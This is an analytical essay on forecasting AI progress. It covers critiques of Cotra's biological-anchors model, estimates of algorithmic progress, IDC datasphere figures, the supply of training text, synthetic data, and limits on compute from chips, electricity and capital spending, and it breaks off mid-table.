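One reason for the low rate is that matching AlexNet was an easy target. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress differed by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Some improvements also help more in larger runs. For example, a method that needed only *C*^0.9 FLOP to do what used to take *C* would cut compute by a factor of about 60 for a run the size of AlexNet's and about 220 for one the size of GPT-3's. A study that retrained only small models would miss most of the benefit for large ones.

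The choice of images over text probably mattered less. Epoch AI reports that Erdil and Besiroglu found a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, in a 2022 study of computer vision. Their 80 per cent interval is about 1.8-fold to 6.0-fold, and even the low end is above the rate that Hernandez and Brown found.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them.

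| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Assumed rate for a transformative model | 1.3–1.4× | 20–30 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 13 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | 2.5× | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 6.3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.7–2.5 years |

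The last two rows measure different things. Catching up with an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation) without counting the larger one's compute. Post-training has a similar effect, and Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves it out. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the post's figure was too high but 3 was too low for catching up.

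If Cotra's model used the higher range from 2023 onwards, with her other assumptions unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would be covered between 2028 and 2030. But her model depends on how fast algorithms improve the largest training runs, and falling costs for smaller copies of existing models are weak evidence of that rate.

Statistical studies that compare published models can also confuse the effects of compute and algorithms. If developers with better algorithms tend to use more compute, these studies attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. If those developers tend to use less compute, the studies underestimate the effect of compute.

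Some advances also can't be measured as compute savings. The original transformer could in principle handle very long texts, but its memory needs left the chips almost idle. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a change in 2019 made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. The compute saved by the 2019 change is hard to estimate, because no realistic amount would have been enough without it.

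### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we cannot infer from one how much the other needs. He also placed Cotra's report, whose median was thirty years away, in a long series of failed forecasts, and invoked "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that experts always expect powerful AI in about thirty years.

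The rule is a weak argument, because a forecast of thirty years will eventually be right or too long. Earlier forecasters in this tradition also didn't follow it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts Moravec's forecasts of AGI at 22 years ahead in 1988 and 41 years ahead in 1999. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* also finds that the comparison with past forecasts does little to undermine the report.

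His more serious doubts are about the anchors, which span thirteen orders of magnitude. It is hard to see why the computation done by ancient worms should be relevant to training a network. Alexander replies that the extremes roughly cancel out and that the choice of anchor matters little compared with the growth rate. To test this, the table gives the year in which effective compute, starting from GPT-3, reaches each anchor's median.

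| Anchor | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

Alexander is right if growth continues at the measured rate, since compute would then reach even the evolution anchor in 2037. At the rate Cotra used, the choice between short and long horizons changed the date by 13 years, so the anchors mattered a good deal in the original forecast and would matter again if growth slowed.

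Yudkowsky's defenders have answered that averaging estimates doesn't help if they have no connection with the truth. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is only slightly off. If five numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But cancellation can't keep the error small if one of the numbers could be wrong by a factor of a million, as the horizon length could. This is a good reason to distrust the width of Cotra's distribution, though it doesn't show that the middle is wrong.

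Epoch AI published a model in 2023 that estimates the compute needed without using the brain. It is based on how well a language model must predict text before an expert would struggle to tell its scientific writing from a person's. The difference between the language model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. In the middle of Epoch AI's range, a human judge would need to read about 21,000 tokens, and an ideal judge is assumed to need 1/53 as many, or about 400. If the judge must be 90 per cent sure, that takes 2.2 units of evidence (ln 9), so the loss must be within 2.2 ÷ 400, or 0.0055, of the minimum. By the Chinchilla formula, this requires about 10³⁴ FLOP.

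Epoch AI treats such figures as upper bounds and scaled this one down to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that is equivalent to nearly 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is within Cotra's range. Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2029, mostly because it used faster growth than Cotra did. The similar compute requirement only mildly supports Cotra's estimate, because the judge's speed came from an internal poll and Epoch AI called the inputs highly speculative.

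Yudkowsky's other main argument was that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Even if the existing approach would not produce advanced AI until the 2050s, people would find a better one sooner, so AI would arrive earlier than Cotra expected. The data since 2020 support his view that the date was too late, but not his explanation, because most of the advance came from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms of the kind Cotra was counting. His defenders point to reasoning models, which use extra compute while they answer, as the shift he had in mind. These models weakened the link between training compute and ability, as GPT-5 showed. But they still run on large pre-trained networks and must repeat the extra computation for every answer, so Alexander seems right that they are a smaller change than the one Yudkowsky described.

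### The growth assumptions and their uncertainty

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the narrower criticism that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repeated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue, because with enough growth in computing any requirement eventually becomes affordable. That assumption has not turned out to be the weak point. Falling prices supplied less than a third of the growth in her model, and spending has mattered more than prices since then. His passing remark that readers should also distrust the algorithmic forecast has held up better than any other criticism of the report. That forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and it was the part of the work on which Cotra had spent the least time.

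Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and also predicted faster algorithmic progress. He objected that Cotra used single values for the core growth rates instead of ranges that could change over time. With her other assumptions unchanged, algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year leads to 2051 and threefold progress leads to 2036. A model that allowed for both rates, and for a range of spending growth, would have given the years before 2030 a probability much higher than 8 per cent. The measured rates support both his prediction and his objection.

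Some readers of the review questioned whether the error was technical. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithmic figure had been higher. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available. In fact, she also considered a 2013 study by Grace of six other fields, though it indicated a similar or slower rate. The commenter noted that Cotra's 2022 update, which brought her median forward to 2040, changed about five other assumptions, so she had room to choose among them. The public record doesn't show whether social pressure affected her estimate.

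A more technical objection concerns the model's compute requirement. Cotra's allowance of 2.5 orders of magnitude for the inefficiency of machine learning came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet the model applies the result specifically to the algorithms of 2020. Twenty years of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate, and by more than nine at threefold a year. Alexander's suggestion that the model works once the growth rates are corrected therefore relies on a requirement that is harder to defend the faster algorithms improve.

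Training runs have tested only the lowest anchor. Grok 4 was trained in 2025 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that equals about 10²⁹ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. This is roughly ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but he confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, while Cotra measures how much experience the system needs for each lesson in training. Language models learn mainly from predicting the next token, which takes less than a second of experience, yet they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, and Grok 4 still fell short of it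 by a factor of about 800.

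## The growth of data to 2035 and the share that can train AI

The Chinchilla study found that developers need more data to make the best use of more compute. They could run short even though the world is forecast to create more than 2,000 zettabytes of data a year by 2035 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), because very little of that is text that could train a language model. All the text on the indexed web takes up about as many bytes as the world now generates in a third of a second.

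### Measuring the world's information, 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies over two decades. Their 302-page statistical appendix cites more than 1,100 sources. They measured storage by the capacity of existing devices, and communication by the amount of information people actually sent or received.

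A page of text takes far more bytes as a photograph than as a text file, so a simple count of bytes would partly measure changes in format. Hilbert and López avoided this by estimating how many bytes would remain after the best available compression. The table gives their results, with doubling times and total growth calculated from the annual rates.

| Capacity | In 2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth, 1986–2007 |
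|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second | 58% | 1.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 0.065 zettabytes | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
| Storage | 0.29 zettabytes | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 zettabytes | 6% | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

The first row shows the world's total computing capacity, which is hard to measure precisely. Koomey and colleagues' data imply a faster rate for personal computers alone, with a doubling about every 13 months. Over 21 years, the two rates produce totals that differ by a factor of almost 50. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams measured a computer's speed.

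Computing capacity grew much faster than storage. By Hilbert and López's figures, the world had about 190 times as much computing power per stored byte in 2007 as in 1986.

### How IDC estimates the datasphere

Most of the widely quoted figures for later years come from the market-research firm IDC. Its "Global DataSphere" is an estimate of all the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume in a year, including data that a device deletes within milliseconds.

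Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning (2018), in *The Digitization of the World*, outline the method:

1. IDC estimates how many devices are in use in each of more than 70 categories, by region and industry. The categories include phones, surveillance cameras, medical scanners, cars and petrol pumps.
2. It estimates how much data these devices create or capture in a year.
3. It adds the data that people and machines copy and consume, and sums the results.

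The total depends heavily on how much data IDC assigns to each device. Reinsel and colleagues estimate that a self-driving car can create more than 3 terabytes an hour. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would add about 1.1 zettabytes a year even if they deleted nearly all of it at once. The method note does not list the assumptions for each device, so outsiders can't check the total. (The disk-drive maker Seagate, which sponsored the study, has an interest in large forecasts, though IDC's later figures were higher still.)

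Much of the datasphere comes from machines. Reinsel and colleagues expected connected devices such as sensors and cameras to create over 90 of the 175 zettabytes they forecast for 2025. Most of the datasphere also consists of copies. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (2026), a talk by IDC's chief executive, Lorenzo Larini, puts original content at a tenth of the total.

### From 33 zettabytes to 2,100

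Reinsel and colleagues put the datasphere at 33 zettabytes in 2018 and forecast 175 for 2025. That is growth by a factor of 5.3 in seven years, or 27 per cent a year, which matches the rate in a chart in their white paper. Press reports, including Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, often gave the annual rate as 61 per cent, but at that rate 33 zettabytes would have grown to about 925 by 2025. The wrong figure may be the growth over two years, since 1.27 × 1.27 is 1.61.

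IDC has revised its forecast several times:

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | – | 163 in 2025 | – |
| November 2018 | 33 in 2018 | 175 in 2025 | 27% |
| March 2021 | 64.2 in 2020 | about 181 in 2025 | 23% |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 132 in 2023 | 394 in 2028 | 24% |
| 2025 edition | about 218 in 2025 | about 539 in 2029 | 25% |

All amounts are in zettabytes. The first row comes from NDTV's *Enterprises Will Create 60 Percent of the World's Data in 2025*, the third from Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* and the fourth from the statistics site Exploding Topics. Larini gives the latest figures as rates, 6.9 petabytes (6.9 million gigabytes) per second in 2025 and 17.1 petabytes per second in 2029. The totals in the last row are these rates multiplied by the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

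The 2018 forecast for 2025 was about 20 per cent below IDC's latest figure of 218 zettabytes, a small error for a forecast seven years ahead. The forecast growth rate may have been even more accurate. According to Exploding Topics, the 394 zettabytes forecast for 2028 are 9.8 times the 2018 level, which would mean IDC now puts 2018 at about 40 zettabytes. If so, data grew by 27 per cent a year from 2018 to 2025, close to the forecast rate.

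This is a weak test, however, because IDC produced both the forecast and the later figure with the same kind of model. IDC (2025) also came out in May 2025, so its figure for that year was partly a forecast. Revisions to the model can also look like changes in the amount of data. In April 2019 the World Economic Forum's *How much data is generated each day?* (2019) still repeated a forecast of 44 zettabytes for 2020, and two years later IDC estimated that the total had been 64.2. Statista's *Volume of data/information created, captured, copied, and consumed worldwide* (2021) attributes the unexpectedly high growth in 2020 to the pandemic, when more people worked, studied and watched films at home. But IDC had also changed its assumptions and calculations, and it is unclear how much of the increase came from those changes.

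The most widely known forecast for 2035 is from the data company Statista, whose *Digital Economy Compass 2019* (2019) projects that the world's data will grow to "more than 2,100 zettabytes in 2035". Some sources give the figure as 2,142 zettabytes, but no forecast 16 years ahead can be that precise.

Statista's forecast looks like an extension of IDC's, though its summary does not explain the method. Statista compares its projection with 33 zettabytes for the previous year, the same as IDC's figure for 2018. The French news site L'Echo du Mardi reports that Statista expected the annual volume to triple or quadruple every five years, or grow by 25 to 32 per cent a year. Growth from 175 zettabytes in 2025 to 2,100 in 2035 would be 28 per cent a year, within that range. For a later chart, Statista estimated the figures for 2021 to 2025 in a similar way, by applying IDC's growth rate to IDC's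 figure for 2020.

If IDC's latest growth rate of 25 per cent continued from 2029 to 2035, the total would also reach about 2,100 zettabytes. The agreement is partly luck, because IDC's forecast now starts higher but grows more slowly. Starting from 218 zettabytes in 2025, average annual growth of 20 per cent would give about 1,350 zettabytes in 2035, and 30 per cent about 3,000. IDC's analysts say the number of devices is growing more slowly in some areas, but people are using them more and generative AI is adding data.

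### How much data people keep

Most of this data soon disappears. Statista reports that people and organisations kept only 2 per cent of 2020's data, about 1.3 zettabytes, into the following year. They could not have kept most of it, because the world's storage devices could hold only 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of the data created that year, and some of that space already held older data.

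The gap between data creation and storage capacity is likely to widen. The 2021 forecasts projected that storage capacity would grow by 19.2 per cent a year and data creation by 23 per cent. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 16 zettabytes in 2025 and would reach about 93 zettabytes in 2035, or 4 per cent of the 2,100 zettabytes of data projected to be created that year. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029* describes the outlook for storage as one of "uncertainty and restraint".

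These storage figures are roughly consistent with Hilbert and López's. Growth from their 0.29 zettabytes in 2007 to IDC's 6.7 in 2020 would be 27 per cent a year, a little above the 23 per cent they measured for earlier years. Part of the difference may be because they corrected for compression and IDC does not seem to have done so.

### The stock of public text

Developers train language models mainly on text that people have written and put online. The best-known estimate of how much of this text exists comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and substantially revised it in 2024.

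The revised paper estimates that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median is 510 trillion, probably because the team simulated the full range of each input instead of multiplying the central values.

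| Source of text | Tokens | 95% range | Size at four bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion | 0.5 petabytes |
| The indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion | 2 petabytes |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion | 12 petabytes |

The last row comes from a different calculation, based on the number of internet users and the amount of text they post. By this method, people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone.

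Much web text is repetitive or badly written, and training on it can make a model worse. Villalobos and colleagues infer from experiments with filtered data that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, though the highest values would take an impractical number of passes, and the team capped the multiplier at five. If 20 per cent of the indexed web is usable and repetition triples its effective size, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens.

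The team's summary of the revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), gives a central estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At four bytes per token, 300 trillion tokens take up 1.2 petabytes. The datasphere of 2025 contained about 180 million times as many bytes.

Forecasts of the datasphere therefore give almost no information about the supply of training text. The two also grow at very different rates. Villalobos and colleagues assume that text on the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. The evidence for this range is thin, because their method of measuring Google's index shows hardly any growth over a decade, even though people keep adding pages. But the exact rate matters little, because developers' need for text more than doubles each year.

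### When developers would use all of it

The team averaged two projections to estimate when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the effective stock. One continued the growth in dataset sizes since 2010, about 2.4-fold a year, from the roughly 10 trillion tokens of the largest datasets at the time. The other calculated how much data training would need from the expected growth in compute. The median date was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. People would still be writing new text then, but much more slowly than developers were increasing their datasets.

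The 2022 version projected that developers would run out of high-quality text in 2024, low-quality text between 2032 and 2040, and images between 2038 and 2046, according to Epoch AI's table of its results. The team had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work even better than curated text, and that repeating data a few times during training did little harm. The team therefore raised its estimate about 30-fold. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock 30 times as large lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for the whole shift from 2024 to 2028.

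The new date should be treated with caution because the first forecast underestimated the supply and failed within two years. Another discovery about what developers can use might move the date again. The team doesn't appear to have revised its June 2024 figures in 2025 or 2026.

A reader can check the date with the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, it gives the number of tokens, *D*, that a run of *C* FLOP needs:

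*D* = √(20*C*/6).

A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens (√(1.67 × 10²⁷)) for a model with two trillion parameters. The number of tokens needed grows as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the number of tokens grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The table starts from Grok 4's release. Its last column is for developers who use five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends.

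| Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Tokens needed with 5× overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| July 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 91 trillion | 204 trillion |
| July 2027 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 204 trillion | 456 trillion |
| July 2028 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 456 trillion | 1,020 trillion |

The need reaches 300 trillion tokens after about two and a half years, at the beginning of 2028. If compute grows only fourfold a year, this happens five months later, and if it grows sixfold, three months earlier. If public text grew by 10 per cent a year, it would happen only four months later. The uncertainty about the stock matters more. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would have lasted until about August 2026, and one of 1,000 trillion would last until mid-2029.

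The calculation's agreement with the published median isn't strong evidence for its result, because both use the same data stock and share a formula. The calculation also assumes that the largest training runs are still growing fivefold each year, which outsiders have not been able to confirm since Grok 4.

Many developers overtrain their models, meaning that they use more text than the rule recommends. Fivefold overtraining multiplies the data needed by √5 at the same compute. Training datasets grow by that much in a year, so the stock of text would run out a year earlier, in 2027 in the team's projections. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold. Villalobos and colleagues found that 100-fold overtraining, which would have used up the stock by 2025, might maximise a developer's profit in some circumstances. They thought this less likely for the largest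 models because it costs so much.

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, well above the 2.2-fold that the rule implies. If compute grows fivefold a year and data 3.7-fold, models can grow only 1.35-fold. Developers cannot keep this up for long, because the number of tokens they need would rise from 41 trillion to 300 trillion in about 18 months.

### Repeated text and larger models

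Repeating text in training can't extend the 300 trillion tokens by much because the estimate already includes repetition. Without it, there are about 100 trillion tokens of usable text, and the training runs in the table would exceed that in the second half of 2026. Developers typically train on their data one to four times. Each further pass improves the model less because it has already learned most of what it can from the text.

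A developer who runs out of new text can still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining and estimate that it could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. This limit follows from the Chinchilla formula, in which limited model size and limited data each account for roughly half of the avoidable loss when a developer divides compute optimally between them. Even a model of unlimited size would remove only the half due to limited size. Increasing size and data together would take about 100 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, so that is roughly the most that increasing size alone can be worth.

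By the Chinchilla rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times as large as Grok 4's. The paper gives a higher limit of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Undertraining would allow further progress, but with diminishing returns.

Algorithmic progress would help too, because some of it lets models learn more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues do not know how large that part is.

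### Private text and other media

Social networks and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens of text that search engines cannot reach. Adding this text to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get all of it, because competing companies own it and using private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. Posts on social networks are probably worse training material than ordinary web pages.

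Hiring people to write would be possible but extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, could produce 70 trillion words at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Images and video are more plentiful, but they contain less usable information than their file sizes suggest. The team counts an image, or a second of video, as equivalent to about 30 tokens. On that basis, the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video. Together they are only about three times as large as the indexed web's text before filtering, and the team concluded that they would not prevent a shortage. The 30-token figure is a rough assumption, and a model that learned more from each second of video would have a much larger supply.

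Scientific data could be larger still. One forecast put genomics data at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, at least 1,600 times the size of the effective text stock. A language model may not be able to learn much from it. In experiments, training on text together with another kind of data can improve results on both, but only for some combinations.

### Synthetic data

Models can also generate training data for other models. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is about 46 trillion tokens, more than the optimal amount under the Chinchilla rule for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

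The problem with synthetic text is quality, because a model trained on another model's output learns its mistakes and tends to lose whatever was rare in the original text. Silicon Canals summarises a 2024 paper in *Nature* that found this effect, called model collapse, when researchers repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones, with the rarest material disappearing first. Another study avoided the collapse by keeping the original human text and adding synthetic text to it. Developers are likely to do the same, since they have no reason to throw away the human text, so the *Nature* result is mainly a warning against careless use of synthetic text.

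Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from synthetic data alone. Developers can run generated code and discard what fails. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues did not know whether synthetic data would work there, but they considered it one of the most promising ways around a data shortage.

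Synthetic data also uses compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, so a developer that generated all its training text with a model of the same size would need a third more compute. If it kept only one token in ten after checking, it would use 20 FLOP per parameter to generate each token it trained on, bringing the total to 26 instead of 6, or 4.3 times as much. At recent growth rates, compute increases by more than that in a year. So where checking works, a shortage of text would probably delay progress rather than stop it.

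### Reinforcement learning

Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast shortly before developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning. This training requires tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers, but hardly any new human text.

Spending part of the compute on reinforcement learning reduces the need for text at a given level of total compute. If a developer spent half of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on reinforcement learning, it would need 29 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule instead of 41 trillion, which would delay the shortage by about five months. If reinforcement learning took 90 per cent of the compute, the developer would need 13 trillion tokens and the delay would be almost a year and a half. These delays are modest because the need for text grows with the square root of compute.

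The supply of good tasks could become the new limit. Programs can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, but much work has no clear right answer, or has one that emerges only months later. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from real-world experiments to go beyond what people already know. Such data could be slow to collect, since a drug trial takes years no matter how many chips a developer owns.

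## How long compute growth can last: chips, power, money and building time to 2035

Training compute grows fivefold a year, faster than the supply of AI chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. If both current rates continue, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power will double each year.

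A frontier training run still uses a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At a third of their peak speed, they could do about 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. A training run on the fivefold trend would then have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of that total. If the share doubles every year, it reaches 10 per cent around the end of 2030 and 100 per cent in 2034. Fivefold growth therefore can't last until 2035 unless chip supply grows faster, and it would probably have to slow years earlier, because developers compete for chips and need some of them to serve users.

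Nearly all the figures on chip supply come from Epoch AI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How a laboratory can outgrow the industry

OpenAI says the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. The world's stock of AI computing grew more slowly, tripling in 2025.

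OpenAI could do this because it started with a small share. At the end of 2025 it still used only 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing in operation. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth, but cloud customers and recommendation systems used much of that capacity. The five companies' AI labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, though Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

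A larger share and longer training runs are enough to explain the trend. If a laboratory's computing capacity grows fourfold a year and its runs get 1.4 times as long, it can increase training compute 5.6-fold without using a larger fraction of its chips for training.

But laboratories cannot keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing for long. In Epoch AI's example, two laboratories together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five years. Some of this growth also comes from capacity that another developer gives up. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

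A developer can also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users. A developer that now devotes a third of its computing to training could at most triple that share, and only if it stopped experimenting and serving customers. Tripling it would cover the gap between fivefold and 2.5-fold annual growth for about 19 months.

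### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. A shortage of logic dies, memory or advanced packaging delays the finished chip. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

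Epoch AI reports that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. They can still get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers and other buyers. In packaging there are few other buyers to outbid, so supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity. Memory supply is slightly more flexible because manufacturers can convert production lines for ordinary memory, as they did in 2024. Even so, memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

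The spare logic capacity won't last indefinitely either. If AI's use of logic capacity grew by 77 per cent a year and total capacity by 15 per cent, AI would need all of it around 2030. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips.

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the AI build-out in 2026, since new factories take years to build. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

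Over a longer period, 2.5-fold growth looks fairly normal. Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, so the surge of 2023 was probably the exception.

### Electricity and the grid

An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling raises peak demand to about 1,700 watts per chip. The 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts of capacity.

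Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* used this as the starting point for a run 5,000 times as large in 2030. It projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts.

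Building power plants costs less than buying chips. In 2024 the study estimated that paying for gas plants and their fuel would add about 20 per cent to a developer's hardware costs. This might rise to 40 per cent by 2030, because the price of computation falls faster than the energy it uses.

The grid is harder to expand. In the United States, new power plants recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to build, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid much of this delay by building gas or solar plants beside the data centre in under two years, although gas plants may also need new pipelines. The country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, so it can build enough to power a few very large training sites, but adding hundreds of gigawatts would be much harder.

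### Capital spending

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 per cent of the world's output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Chip performance per dollar is improving 1.49-fold a year, so their spending buys 2.5 times as much computing each year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the growth in chip sales.

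According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference.

Fast-growing revenue could persuade investors to provide the money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must rise 68 per cent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would pass 5 per cent of today's world output in just over three years and reach about $105 trillion in 2035, roughly everything the world now produces. AI would have to make the economy grow much faster to pay for that.

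### Building time and the lead-time argument

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that such delays would soon slow the growth of computing power, even if investors had enough money. Nobody knows how profitable a thousandfold increase would be, so investors are likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see how much revenue the resulting models bring in, and then decide whether to fund the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so the time between decisions grows.

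| What a developer needs | Its investment in computing | Time before it can use it |
|---|---|---|
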